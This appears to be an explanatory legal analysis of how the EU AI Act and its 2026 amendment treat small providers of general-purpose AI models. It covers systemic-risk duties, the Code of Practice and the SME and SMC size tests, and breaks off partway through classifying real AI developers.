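# Provider size and simplified compliance under the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

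## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and the two kinds of proportionality

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. One chapter concerns the large trained models that a company can build into products such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a search engine. The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses its AI Office to supervise the companies that make these models. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI ("the 2026 amendment").

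The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models are supposed to be proportionate in two ways. Duties should increase with the risk a model poses, and they should take account of the provider's size.

### Models, providers and systemic risk

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different downstream products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces the article as amended. A model that drafts letters, translates and fixes code meets the definition, but one that only reads chest X-rays does not.

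"Significant generality" is hard to apply in borderline cases, so in July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines with a rule of thumb based on training compute, the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations) used in training. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick, shows that the threshold rose from 10^22 operations to 10^23. The model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. This test is only indicative, and the Act's definition prevails.

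A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, for payment or free of charge. Companies, public bodies and private individuals can all be providers, inside or outside the EU. There is no minimum size, so a ten-person start-up that releases a general-purpose model is a provider in the same sense as Google. A business that builds a product on somebody else's model is a "downstream provider", which does not by itself make it subject to the duties for model providers.

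Providers of some general-purpose models have a second, heavier set of duties. The Act calls these models general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, or systemic-risk models for short. Systemic risk comes specifically from high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that use the model.

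Regulators cannot easily measure high-impact capabilities, so Article 51 uses training compute as a proxy. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the indicative figure for a general-purpose model. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of models above this threshold, all of which are old by the standards of late 2026.

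A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The notification can include arguments that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. Article 51 contains no test of the provider's headcount or turnover.

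### What every provider owes, and what Article 55 adds

Article 53 applies to providers of all general-purpose models and contains four main duties:

- Write technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, keep it current, and give it to the AI Office on request.
- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal obligations.
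- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting the notices with which rightsholders reserve their works from data mining.
- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers are exempt from the two documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights (the numbers that training produced), its architecture and information on its use. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The legislators explicitly excluded models with systemic risk from this exemption, but Articles 51 to 56 contain no equivalent sentence about small providers.

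Article 55 applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, who must also meet the obligations in Article 53. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level arising from the model's development, release or use. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

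Article 53 mostly requires records and a policy, which a small team can produce if the forms are reasonable. Article 55 requires experiments, engineering and security work, which take specialists and computing time. Any concession to small providers therefore means something different under each article.

### The Code of Practice

Both articles are short. As CSET pointed out, a duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" leaves a provider unsure what to do in practice. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is meant to provide that guidance. According to the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the text in a process open to many kinds of stakeholder. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed it as an adequate way to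 demonstrate compliance with the Act.

The Code has three chapters. The Transparency chapter provides a standard form for the two documentation duties in Article 53, and the Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) links these two chapters to points (a) to (c) of Article 53(1). The AI Office's separate template covers the training summary in point (d).

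The Safety and Security chapter is much the longest and serves Article 55. A company that has signed it (a signatory) first writes a Framework, a standing description of how it assesses and reduces systemic risk across its models. For each model it then has to identify the risks, and four of them are compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over the model
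- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The signatory develops scenarios for how each risk could arise, runs evaluations, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It compares the results with risk tiers that it set in advance, so that it cannot change them just before a launch. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It then explains to the AI Office, in a Model Report, why it considers the model's remaining risks acceptable. CSET judged in 2025 that these steps went far beyond what companies in the industry, including the largest, were doing at the time.

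Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must still show the European Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" with the Act. The Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. CSET describes this benefit as a "presumption of conformity", which slightly overstates it. Under Articles 53 and 55, that presumption applies to providers that meet European harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that EU product law relies on. Until such a standard exists, providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, which is weaker than a presumption of conformity.

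In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, the same as in August. They include Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere and ServiceNow. The other twelve are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER. Many of these twelve look small next to the large American companies, but the list gives no staff or turnover figures, so we can't tell from it which would qualify for any relief. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not on the list.

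Under Article 56, a provider without a systemic-risk model can sign a whole code of practice or only the parts that cover Article 53, so a full signature does not imply that a company makes such a model. A small company that has signed all three chapters has in effect agreed in advance how it would meet Article 55 if one of its models crossed the systemic-risk threshold.

### When the duties apply

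The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to the Commission's question-and-answer page for companies, the AI Office held technical dialogue during that year with providers of the most advanced models, most of whom had signed the Code.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information and documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission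 was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The 2026 amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for general-purpose AI models.

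### Proportionality, by risk and by size

Proportionality is a general principle of EU law that binds the regulator. Anything the Commission demands of a company must be reasonable in relation to the purpose of the demand. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) set out the test in three parts in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity.

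A measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if it serves a legitimate aim consistently and with at least a minimal effect. It is necessary if no less restrictive measure would work equally well. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit, and a measure can fail this test even if it is necessary.

Suppose the AI Office asked a provider for a complete copy of its training data to check its copyright policy. The request would probably be suitable, but it would not be necessary if a sample and a few specific questions would reveal just as much. Even if only the full copy would do, the request could still fail if the burden of supplying it were far out of proportion to the issue. Regulators have some discretion in these judgements when the evidence is complex and a court would be no better placed to weigh it afterwards.

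The Act and the Code apply proportionality in two ways. Risk-based proportionality adjusts a duty to the probability and severity of the harm a model could cause, which is how Article 3 defines risk. A warehouse full of fireworks needs thicker walls than a warehouse full of books, whoever owns it. Article 55 adds to the duties in Article 53 on this basis.

Size-based proportionality adjusts a duty to the provider's staff, money and capacity. For example, a corner shop can file shorter annual accounts than a supermarket chain, although both sell the same bread. Recital 6 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies this approach on the ground that small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs), the next size class up, struggle with administrative burden. Both therefore need targeted support and proportionality in how authorities implement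 the AI Act. The recital extends existing relief to SMCs "where appropriate", provided that the Act's level of protection is maintained.

Article 56 contains both kinds of proportionality. The risk measures in a code of practice must be proportionate to the risks, and reporting commitments must reflect differences in providers' size and capacity. Lighter duties for a low-risk model give up little protection because there is little harm to prevent. When duties are lighter because the provider is small, they reduce its burden but not the harm its model could do.

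Proportionality to risk and proportionality to provider size usually support the same treatment, because the small company's model is also the less dangerous one. They conflict when a small company trains a high-risk model. If a company of forty people trained a model using more than 10^25 operations, the model would belong in the same risk category as those of Google and OpenAI, and Article 55 would apply to it. But the company would still have a claim to simpler treatment because of its size.

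The three-part test does not decide the matter by itself, because Mougan and colleagues consider both the model's risk profile and the provider's capacity when they weigh burden against benefit. Giving size too much weight means that a dangerous model gets thinner checks because its provider is short of staff, but ignoring size entirely may leave such models to companies that can afford a large safety department. Much depends on which requirements are relaxed for small companies, since a shorter form and a skipped safety test both count as relief, but only the skipped test leaves a risk unexamined.

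## Where the AI Act adjusts duties to risk and where to size

The AI Act gives different legal weight to risk and to provider size when it adjusts duties. One article makes measures against systemic risk proportionate to the likelihood and severity of the harm. Provider size appears in two sentences. One is in an article and covers only performance indicators and reporting. The other is in a recital and is broader in scope, but it is not legally binding.

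### Recital 109

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, in which the legislators give their reasons. The Act's broadest statement on small model providers is in Recital 109, which is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 109*, a page in the law firm's online guide to the Act. Under the recital, compliance with model providers' obligations should take "due account of the size of the provider", and SMEs and start-ups should have simpler ways to comply that are not excessively expensive and do not discourage the use of general-purpose AI models.

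Under recital 109, a company's size affects how it complies, but the obligations stay the same. A start-up might describe its training process on a shorter form, but it must still provide the description. The sentence on size begins "Without prejudice to Union copyright law", so a small company must respect the same rights as a large one when it collects training data. The recital mentions only SMEs, not SMCs, because the 2026 amendment changed articles and annexes of the Act but left the original recitals alone.

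It is less clear whether the sentence covers the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. The recital refers to the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models, which include companies with systemic-risk models. But the recitals on systemic risk begin only after it, and Article 55 describes its duties as additional to those in Articles 53 and 54. The narrower reading, which leaves out Article 55, fits the structure of the Act slightly better. The Code nevertheless follows the wider reading, since its Safety and Security chapter also has simplified routes for small companies.

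Recital 109 also makes an allowance for the type of provider. Under it, people who develop models for non-professional or scientific research purposes should not need to comply, although voluntary compliance is encouraged. The Act's articles support this exception. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and under Article 3 a provider makes a model available on the market only "in the course of a commercial activity". The recital's sentence on size has much less support in the articles.

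### The risk clause and the size clause in Article 56

That support is in Article 56, which governs codes of practice and deals separately with risk and size. Under Article 56(2)(d), in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, the measures and procedures for assessing and managing systemic risks, "including the documentation thereof", must be proportionate to the risks and reflect their severity and probability. They must also take account of how risks can emerge along the chain from the model's developer to its final users. The clause does not mention the provider's staff, budget or size.

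Under Article 56(5), companies that take part in a code should report regularly to the AI Office on how they have carried out their commitments, what measures they took and what resulted. Key performance indicators and reporting commitments must reflect "differences in size and capacity between various participants". This wording applies to more than SMEs, so it would cover a company of 600 people that signs the same code as Google.

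Suppose a company with forty employees has a model that might help a novice make a nerve agent. Under Article 56(2)(d), how thoroughly the company tests the model should depend on how likely that is and how many people could die. Under Article 56(5), the company could send the AI Office shorter or less frequent progress reports than Google does. Neither clause gives a code of practice a basis for letting the company test less because it is small.

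The boundary is harder to draw for paperwork. A Model Report falls under the risk clause because it documents a risk assessment, but it also looks like reporting because the company sends it to the AI Office. The most natural way to reconcile the two clauses is to let risk determine what the company has to find out and write down, and let size affect the format and timing of what it sends. The Act doesn't say this explicitly, so the drafters of a code have some room to decide.

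Article 56(5)'s provision on key performance indicators has had little effect so far. Under it, indicators can "reflect" differences in size without there being a separate set for SMEs, although a guide for small businesses on artificialintelligenceact.eu presents separate indicators as something the Act promises. Article 56(4) also makes indicators optional, since a code should include them only "as appropriate". The December 2024 draft of the Code contained indicators, but the final version is built from commitments and measures.

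Both clauses govern what a code should contain and do not give an individual company a right to lighter treatment. Article 56(5) refers only to participants in a code. A small provider that declines to sign has to persuade the Commission that its alternative means of compliance are adequate. It can cite recital 109 and the general principle of proportionality, but not the size clause.

### No small-provider exemption in Articles 53 and 55

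Articles 53 and 55 set out the duties. Article 53(2) contains an exemption for open-source providers, and Article 54(6) releases the same providers from the requirement that those based outside the EU appoint a representative there. Both exceptions depend on how the company releases the model, and neither applies if the model presents systemic risk. Although the legislators wrote these exceptions, they wrote none for small companies in this part of the Act.

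The Commission cannot easily add an adjustment for provider size either. Article 53(6) lets it amend the annexes that list the required documentation, but only "in light of evolving technological developments". One of those annexes, Annex XI, adjusts the documentation to the size of the model rather than the size of the provider.

Article 55 imposes the same four duties on all "providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Among other things, providers must evaluate their models using protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" and ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These standards depend on the technology and on what the company has to protect. If a thief could do as much damage with a start-up's model as with Google's, the two models should need about equally strong protection.

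### What a recital can change

Recital 109 therefore goes further than the articles. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site about the Act, a recital has no binding force by itself, but courts and regulators use it to interpret the articles. The EU's Court of Justice was firmer in *Nilsson* (1998), holding that nobody can rely on a law's preamble to depart from its provisions.

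A recital has most influence where an article uses a word that is open to interpretation, such as "adequate" in Article 55. Suppose a small company rents space in a well-protected data centre and hires an outside security firm, while a large competitor runs its own facilities with its own security department. If both arrangements protect the model equally well, recital 109 is a good reason for the AI Office to accept the small company's cheaper one. The recital would not help a company that left its model's weights on a poorly protected server because it couldn't afford anything better, since the AI Office would then be using a recital to cancel part of an article.

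The same applies to evaluation. The AI Office could accept a small provider's short write-up of a state-of-the-art test, or a test the provider bought from a specialist firm. An obsolete test would not meet the wording of Article 55, whoever ran it. Still, "state of the art" and "adequate" leave much room for interpretation, and a provider could cite recital 109 in borderline cases.

### How the size language entered the Act

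An earlier draft of the Act did exempt small companies. In May 2022, France held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate EU laws. It circulated new articles on general-purpose AI that month in the Council's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). Under Article 55a(3) of this draft, the requirements for general-purpose AI systems "shall not apply to micro, small and medium-sized enterprises".

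This would have been a large exemption. The requirements covered risk management, data quality, technical documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity, and applied to general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses. An SME would not have had to meet any of them, however capable its system was. The same article also excused microenterprises, the smallest class of SME, from running a quality management system, but the drafters specified that these firms still had to meet the rules on risk management, monitoring and incident reporting. The exemption for general-purpose AI had no such condition.

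The draft predates ChatGPT by six months and has no category for systemic risk. The governments adopted their common position on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the EU's press release *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), days after ChatGPT came out. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed its own duties for what it called foundation models. Neither the Council's position nor the Parliament's provided for codes of practice.

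In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal paper that opposed untested binding rules for foundation models and called for mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. Codes of practice then entered the text during the closing negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission, and the paper is the most likely source of the idea. Article 56(5) is a rule about those codes, so its size clause must date from the same stage. Recital 109 probably does too, at least in its present form, because it describes duties that took shape in those talks. The negotiators left no public record of the talks, so we don't know who asked for the size language or whether it was compensation for giving up something stronger.

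The 2022 French draft exempted small providers of general-purpose AI, but the 2024 Act replaced that exemption with the simplified compliance described in recital 109. The exemption for microenterprises changed in the same way, as the Act only allows them to meet the quality management duty in a simplified form. This is a reason not to read recital 109 as excusing small companies from a duty altogether, since that would restore much of what was dropped from the draft. The argument is limited because the 2022 exemption belonged to a different set of duties, which the legislators later replaced.

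### What the 2026 amendment changed

Before 2026, the Act referred to SMEs in several places but did not define them in Article 3, its list of definitions. The 2026 amendment added definitions of SME and SMC there as points (14a) and (14b), which take their staff and financial limits from existing Commission recommendations.

It then widened the relief for high-risk AI systems, meaning products for sensitive uses such as recruitment or credit scoring. The European Union's official text contains three main provisions on the paperwork and internal organisation of their providers:

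| Provision | Who benefits | What they may do | Limit in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11(1), technical documentation | SMEs and SMCs | Use a simplified Commission form, which certification bodies must accept | The form has to cover the same listed elements |
| Article 17(2), quality management | All providers, "in particular" SMEs and SMCs | Scale the system to the size of the organisation | The required rigour and level of protection still apply |
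| Article 63(1), quality management | SMEs without partner or linked enterprises | Meet certain elements in a simplified way, following Commission guidelines | The level of protection and the need to meet the high-risk requirements stay the same |

Article 63(1) previously covered only microenterprises. The amendment extended it to all SMEs but not to SMCs, so a company that grows from an SME into an SMC loses this concession but keeps the other two. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists priority access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) and lower caps on fines among the benefits for SMCs.

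The amending regulation left the duties of model providers unchanged. It amends no article between Articles 50 and 56, and in Article 56 it replaces only paragraph 6. Articles 53 and 55 therefore gained no size relief, and the size clause in Article 56(5) kept its 2024 wording. ACT, a trade association for small technology businesses, had lobbied for the changes on high-risk systems and welcomed several of them. Its list of unmet requests included "No parallel relief for GPAI [general-purpose AI] obligations".

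ACT's complaint is partly about timing, because the amendment postponed the high-risk rules while the model rules already applied. ACT also speaks for members who build "on or with" foundation models, and many such companies are downstream providers that don't have the duties in Articles 53 and 55. But ACT is right about the text, and the amendment gave a small company that trains its own model nothing new in those two articles.

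The European Union gave no specific reason for this omission. According to Recital 6 of the amendment, SMEs and SMCs struggle with administrative burden, which is presumably as true of small model developers as of small makers of recruitment software. A likely explanation is that the amendment mainly responded to problems with the high-risk rules, where technical standards and national authorities were running late. The legislators considered company size in 2026 but did not change the model duties.

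### The floor in Article 17(2)

Article 17(2) is the clearest example in the Act of a provision that eases a duty for smaller providers but keeps a minimum standard. Providers of high-risk systems must run a quality management system, which covers matters such as testing procedures, data handling and record-keeping. Its implementation must be proportionate to the size of the organisation, but providers must "in any event" respect the degree of rigour and the level of protection that their systems need in order to comply.

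Article 17(2) allows providers to manage quality in ways that suit their size. For example, a six-person company that sells software for marking exams could put one employee in charge of quality and write its testing procedure on two pages, while a multinational selling a similar product might need a department and a manual. Both companies still have to find out whether the software marks some groups of pupils unfairly.

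The model rules have no equivalent sentence. Recital 109 protects copyright law from size-based relief but does not mention safety, and Article 56(5) allows a code to vary reporting without setting a minimum. This could suggest that legislators were less worried about small companies' models than about their recruitment software, which would be odd because some of those models could present systemic risk.

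A better explanation is that Article 17(2) needs a minimum standard because it makes the legal duty itself vary with the provider's size. Under Article 55, every company with a systemic-risk model must assess and mitigate the risks in full, whatever its size, so no separate minimum is needed.

This works less well in a code of practice. Its drafters have to turn Article 55 into specific steps, and recital 109 encourages them to simplify some of these for SMEs. A sentence like the one in Article 17(2) would make the limit on simplification explicit. Without it, they have to infer the limit from Article 55 and from the requirement in Article 56(2)(d) that measures be proportionate to the risks. Both lead to the same minimum, but a company or an official in a hurry could miss it more easily than an express rule.

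### The legal effect of the Code

The value of the Code's simplified route to a small company depends on the Code's legal status, which some commentators have overstated. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, write that complying with the Code "provides a presumption of conformity" with the corresponding requirements of the Act, and CSET used the same term in 2025. A presumption of conformity would be valuable because the regulator would have to assume that the company meets the law unless it had grounds to conclude otherwise.

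Recital 41 of the 2026 amendment rejects this description. Codes of practice, it explains, have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". This is also only a recital, but here the articles agree with it, since Articles 53(4) and 55(2) reserve the presumption for harmonised standards. (For providers' right to rely on a code, the recital cites Article 54(2), which is about representatives in the EU. It must mean Article 55(2).)

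This was already the law before 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) told clients within two weeks of the Code's publication that it provided no presumption of conformity. The Code's opening objectives, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The mistake is understandable because signing does have a benefit. Signatories can expect the AI Office to concentrate on whether they kept their commitments.

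The legislators stated the point in 2026 because they were removing one of the Commission's powers. Under the 2024 version of Article 56(6), the Commission could use an implementing act, which is binding, to approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union". The Act did not explain what this would mean for companies that had not signed. The new paragraph drops this power and has the Commission assess whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publish the result. The Commission can no longer use this route to extend the Code, with its concessions for small companies, to providers that have not signed.

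A harmonised standard could give small providers stronger protection. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to request more standardisation work, but only for high-risk systems. Until there is a standard for general-purpose models, a small signatory that follows a simplified route has only good evidence that it complied. The AI Office can still conclude that the company breached Article 55 if it finds that the simplified route left a serious risk unexamined.

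## Which companies count as small

The AI Act has two categories of small company, SMEs and SMCs, and takes the limits for both from Commission recommendations. Both tests apply a staff limit first and then financial limits. The Commission was comparing shops with factories when it wrote the older recommendation in 2003, and the financial ceilings it set give odd results for a company with a billion euros in the bank and nothing to sell yet.

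### The two tests

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003) sets the SME limits and divides SMEs into three classes. The Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) sets the SMC limits. A company must meet the staff limit and at least one of the two financial ceilings.

| Category | Staff | Annual turnover | Or balance sheet total |
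|---|---|---|---|
| Microenterprise (SME) | Fewer than 10 | Up to €2 million | Up to €2 million |
| Small enterprise (SME) | Fewer than 50 | Up to €10 million | Up to €10 million |
| Medium-sized enterprise (SME) | Fewer than 250 | Up to €50 million | Up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap (SMC) | Fewer than 750 | Up to €150 million | Up to €129 million |

The 2003 text joins the two ceilings with an unclear "and/or", but the European Commission's *User guide to the SME Definition* (2020) confirms that a company can exceed one of them and still be an SME. The recitals of the SMC recommendation contain the same rule. Europalov, a Norwegian site about EU law, reproduces them in English in *Kommisjonsrekommandasjon (EU) 2025/1099 av 21. mai 2025 om definisjonen av små midcap-bedrifter* (2025).

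The staff figure is an average over the year. Someone who works half-time counts as half a person, and so does a full-time employee who joins in July. Owner-managers count, as do seconded and agency workers if national law treats them as employees, but apprentices do not. If a developer pays an outside firm to label its training data, the labellers would normally count as the outside firm's staff.

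Turnover is income from sales, after rebates and without VAT. Money from investors is not turnover, but it increases the balance sheet total, which is roughly the value of what the company owns.

### A company with 60 staff and €1.5 billion in cash

A company with 60 staff, no sales and €1.5 billion in cash raised from investors to train a large model is an SME if none of its investors counts as a partner or linked enterprise. It meets the staff limit, and it needs to meet only one of the two financial ceilings. Its turnover of zero is below the turnover ceiling, so it qualifies even though its balance sheet is about 35 times the €43 million ceiling.

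The company has more than 50 staff, so it counts as medium-sized. If it had nine staff and the same €1.5 billion, it would count as a microenterprise.

This result depends on the rule that a company has to meet only one of the two ceilings. If this company had to meet both, its finances would exclude it from either category, and it would be in the same size class as Google.

The European Commission had a sensible reason in 2003 for letting companies meet either the turnover limit or the balance-sheet limit. Trading companies have a high turnover for their size, so a turnover limit alone would have excluded some wholesalers that were no bigger than a small factory. The 2003 recitals do not discuss companies with huge assets and no sales. One of the 2025 SMC recitals describes the financial ceilings as a way to exclude companies with "exceptionally high assets", but it excludes a company only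 if it exceeds both ceilings, so high assets alone are not enough to exclude it.

The Commission would have little basis for refusing to treat such a company as an SME. Its user guide reserves the category for companies within the "spirit" of the recommendation, and says that a company with access to significant additional resources might not qualify. But the resources it refers to are ownership, partnerships and links with other enterprises, and it does not mention a company's own cash. The guide also has no legal force.

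Once the company starts selling, its category will depend on turnover alone, because its balance sheet is already over every ceiling. It would become an SMC if turnover rose above €50 million a year, and a large company above €150 million, even if it still had 60 staff.

### Partner enterprises, linked enterprises and investors

A company with a powerful owner may have to add the owner's figures to its own. The rules depend on how much one enterprise holds in the other, in either direction:

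- Below 25% of the capital and voting rights, neither adds anything. A company with no larger holding on either side is autonomous and uses only its own figures.
- From 25% up to the point of control, the two are partner enterprises. The company adds a share of its partner's staff, turnover and balance sheet equal to the percentage held.
- If one controls the other, they are linked enterprises, and the company adds all of the other's figures. Control usually means a majority of the votes, but it can also come from a right to appoint most of the board, or from a contract.

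If a chipmaker with 40,000 staff bought 30% of the 60-person company, the company would have to add 12,000 people to its headcount and would be neither an SME nor an SMC. If the chipmaker bought 24%, the company would add nobody. Four technology firms with no ties to one another could each hold 24%, or 96% in total, and the company would still be an SME.

Investors that are linked to one another count as a group. The European Commission gives the example of three investors that each own 20% of a company, where the first controls the second and the second controls the third. Together they hold 60%, so the company has to add all three investors' figures in full. It also has to add a proportional share of the figures of companies linked to its partners, but it can ignore its partners' own partners.

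The 25% rule has exceptions for investors the Commission wanted to encourage. Venture capital companies, public investment corporations, institutional investors, universities, non-profit research centres and small local authorities can each hold up to 50% without becoming partners, as long as they are not linked to the company. The exception also covers business angels, individuals who regularly invest in young companies, if their combined investment in the company is below €1.25 million. For SMCs, that limit is €5 million and the exception also covers private equity funds. A company is neither an SME nor an SMC if public bodies not covered by these exceptions control 25% or more of it.

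The 60-person company could therefore still be an SME if a venture capital firm owned 40% of it, but not if a cloud provider did, because the exception does not cover ordinary companies that invest in their customers. It is less clear whether the exception covers a cloud provider's own venture capital arm. The arm may well be a venture capital company, but it is also linked to its parent, and the recommendation does not define "venture capital company".

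If a venture capital firm controls the company, the two are linked, and the company also has to add the figures of every other business the firm controls. Under the SMC rules, however, an investment fund, its manager and its other companies do not count as linked if they keep separate accounts and the fund has a plan to sell its stake. So a 60-person company controlled by a fund might fail the SME test because of the fund's other businesses but still qualify as an SMC.

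The AI Act's definition of an SME refers only to Article 2 of the annex to the 2003 recommendation, which contains the ceilings, while the ownership rules are in Articles 3 and 6. A company could argue that the Act left those rules out, but it would probably lose, because nobody can apply the ceilings without knowing whose staff and money to count. In addition, according to the recitals of the 2026 amendment, the definition should correspond to the one in the annex, with no restriction to a single article.

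### Growth and the two-year rule

A company determines its size category from its latest approved annual accounts. If it goes over a limit, it keeps its category until it has been over for two consecutive years. Likewise, a large company that shrinks becomes an SME only after two consecutive years within the limits.

If the 60-person company sold nothing in 2026, €90 million of services in 2027 and €300 million in 2028, it would still be an SME until it closed its 2028 accounts. The rule is meant to protect companies near a ceiling from the effect of one unusual year. It also protects an AI company whose sales grow from zero to hundreds of millions, even though the first year above the ceiling is not unusual for such a company.

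New companies have no approved accounts, so they make an estimate in good faith. According to the user guide, the estimate should be a business plan that runs until the company expects to have sales. A developer that plans years of research before its first product can honestly estimate a turnover of zero.

According to the Commission's guide, however, a company can lose its SME status immediately if a merger or acquisition takes it over the limits, because a change of owner is not usually temporary. If Google bought the 60-person company, that company would stop being an SME on the day of the purchase.

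### Companies outside the EU

Neither test depends on where a company is based. The 2003 recommendation defines an enterprise as any entity engaged in an economic activity, whatever its legal form, and the definitions in the AI Act add nothing about location. A start-up in San Francisco or Hangzhou can therefore meet the definitions as easily as one in Paris, although the recitals of the 2026 amendment give the needs of EU companies as the reason for the relief.

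Location is also irrelevant for owners and subsidiaries. A Paris company under the control of an American group has to add the American staff.

Checking whether a company counts as small is harder outside the EU. Companies can declare their own status, including their ownership and figures, and authorities can then investigate. Many private American companies publish no accounts, so the AI Office would have to ask for them.

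### Start-ups, and a second definition of an SMC

The AI Act mentions start-ups in several places but does not define them. The amended Article 1 refers to "SMEs, including start-ups", which suggests that a start-up is one kind of SME. If so, start-ups have no rights beyond those of other SMEs, and a young company that outgrows the SME limits cannot claim relief by calling itself a start-up.

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2026/720* (2026) has since defined an "innovative startup" for other purposes. Such a company is autonomous, is less than ten years old, and has fewer than 100 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. It must also meet a test of innovation, for example by spending at least 10% of its operating costs on research and development. The AI Act's new definitions do not refer to this recommendation.

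It would not exclude rich companies in any case. The 60-person company has no turnover, so it could be an innovative startup even with €1.5 billion in cash. If it were growing fast enough, it could also be an "innovative scaleup", because a balance sheet above €10 million is sufficient for that category. The Commission, however, intended the two categories not to overlap.

SMCs will soon have a second definition. The agreed text in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) raises the limits to fewer than 1,000 staff and either €200 million in turnover or €172 million in assets. It amends laws on data protection, batteries and investment prospectuses, among others, but not the AI Act. Parliament adopted the regulation on 24 November by 572 votes to 44, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Imprese*. Three days later, European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026)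 reported that the Council still had to adopt it formally. Once it applies, an AI developer with 800 staff could be an SMC under data protection law and a large company under the AI Act.

### How real developers compare

Most AI developers are private companies that publish little about their finances, so any classification has to rely on announcements and press reports, which go out of date quickly. The figures for the five companies below date from 2024 to early 2026, and some of them will have changed category since.

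Safe Superintelligence, an American company that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, is the closest to the 60-person example. In spring 2025 it reportedly had about 20 staff, no product and $3 billion from investors. That made it small by staff and turnover. It had not disclosed how much each investor held, but investors in its latest round had received only about 6% of the company for $2 billion, at a reported valuation of $32 billion. It was probably an SME, but it had no model on the EU market and so had no obligations as a provider yet.

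Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. Investors bought roughly a sixth of the company in that round, so none could have reached 25% through it alone. The company had about 30 staff at its launch in February 2025 and released its first product, a service for customising models, that October. It too was probably an SME in 2025, and whether it stays one depends on its sales since then.

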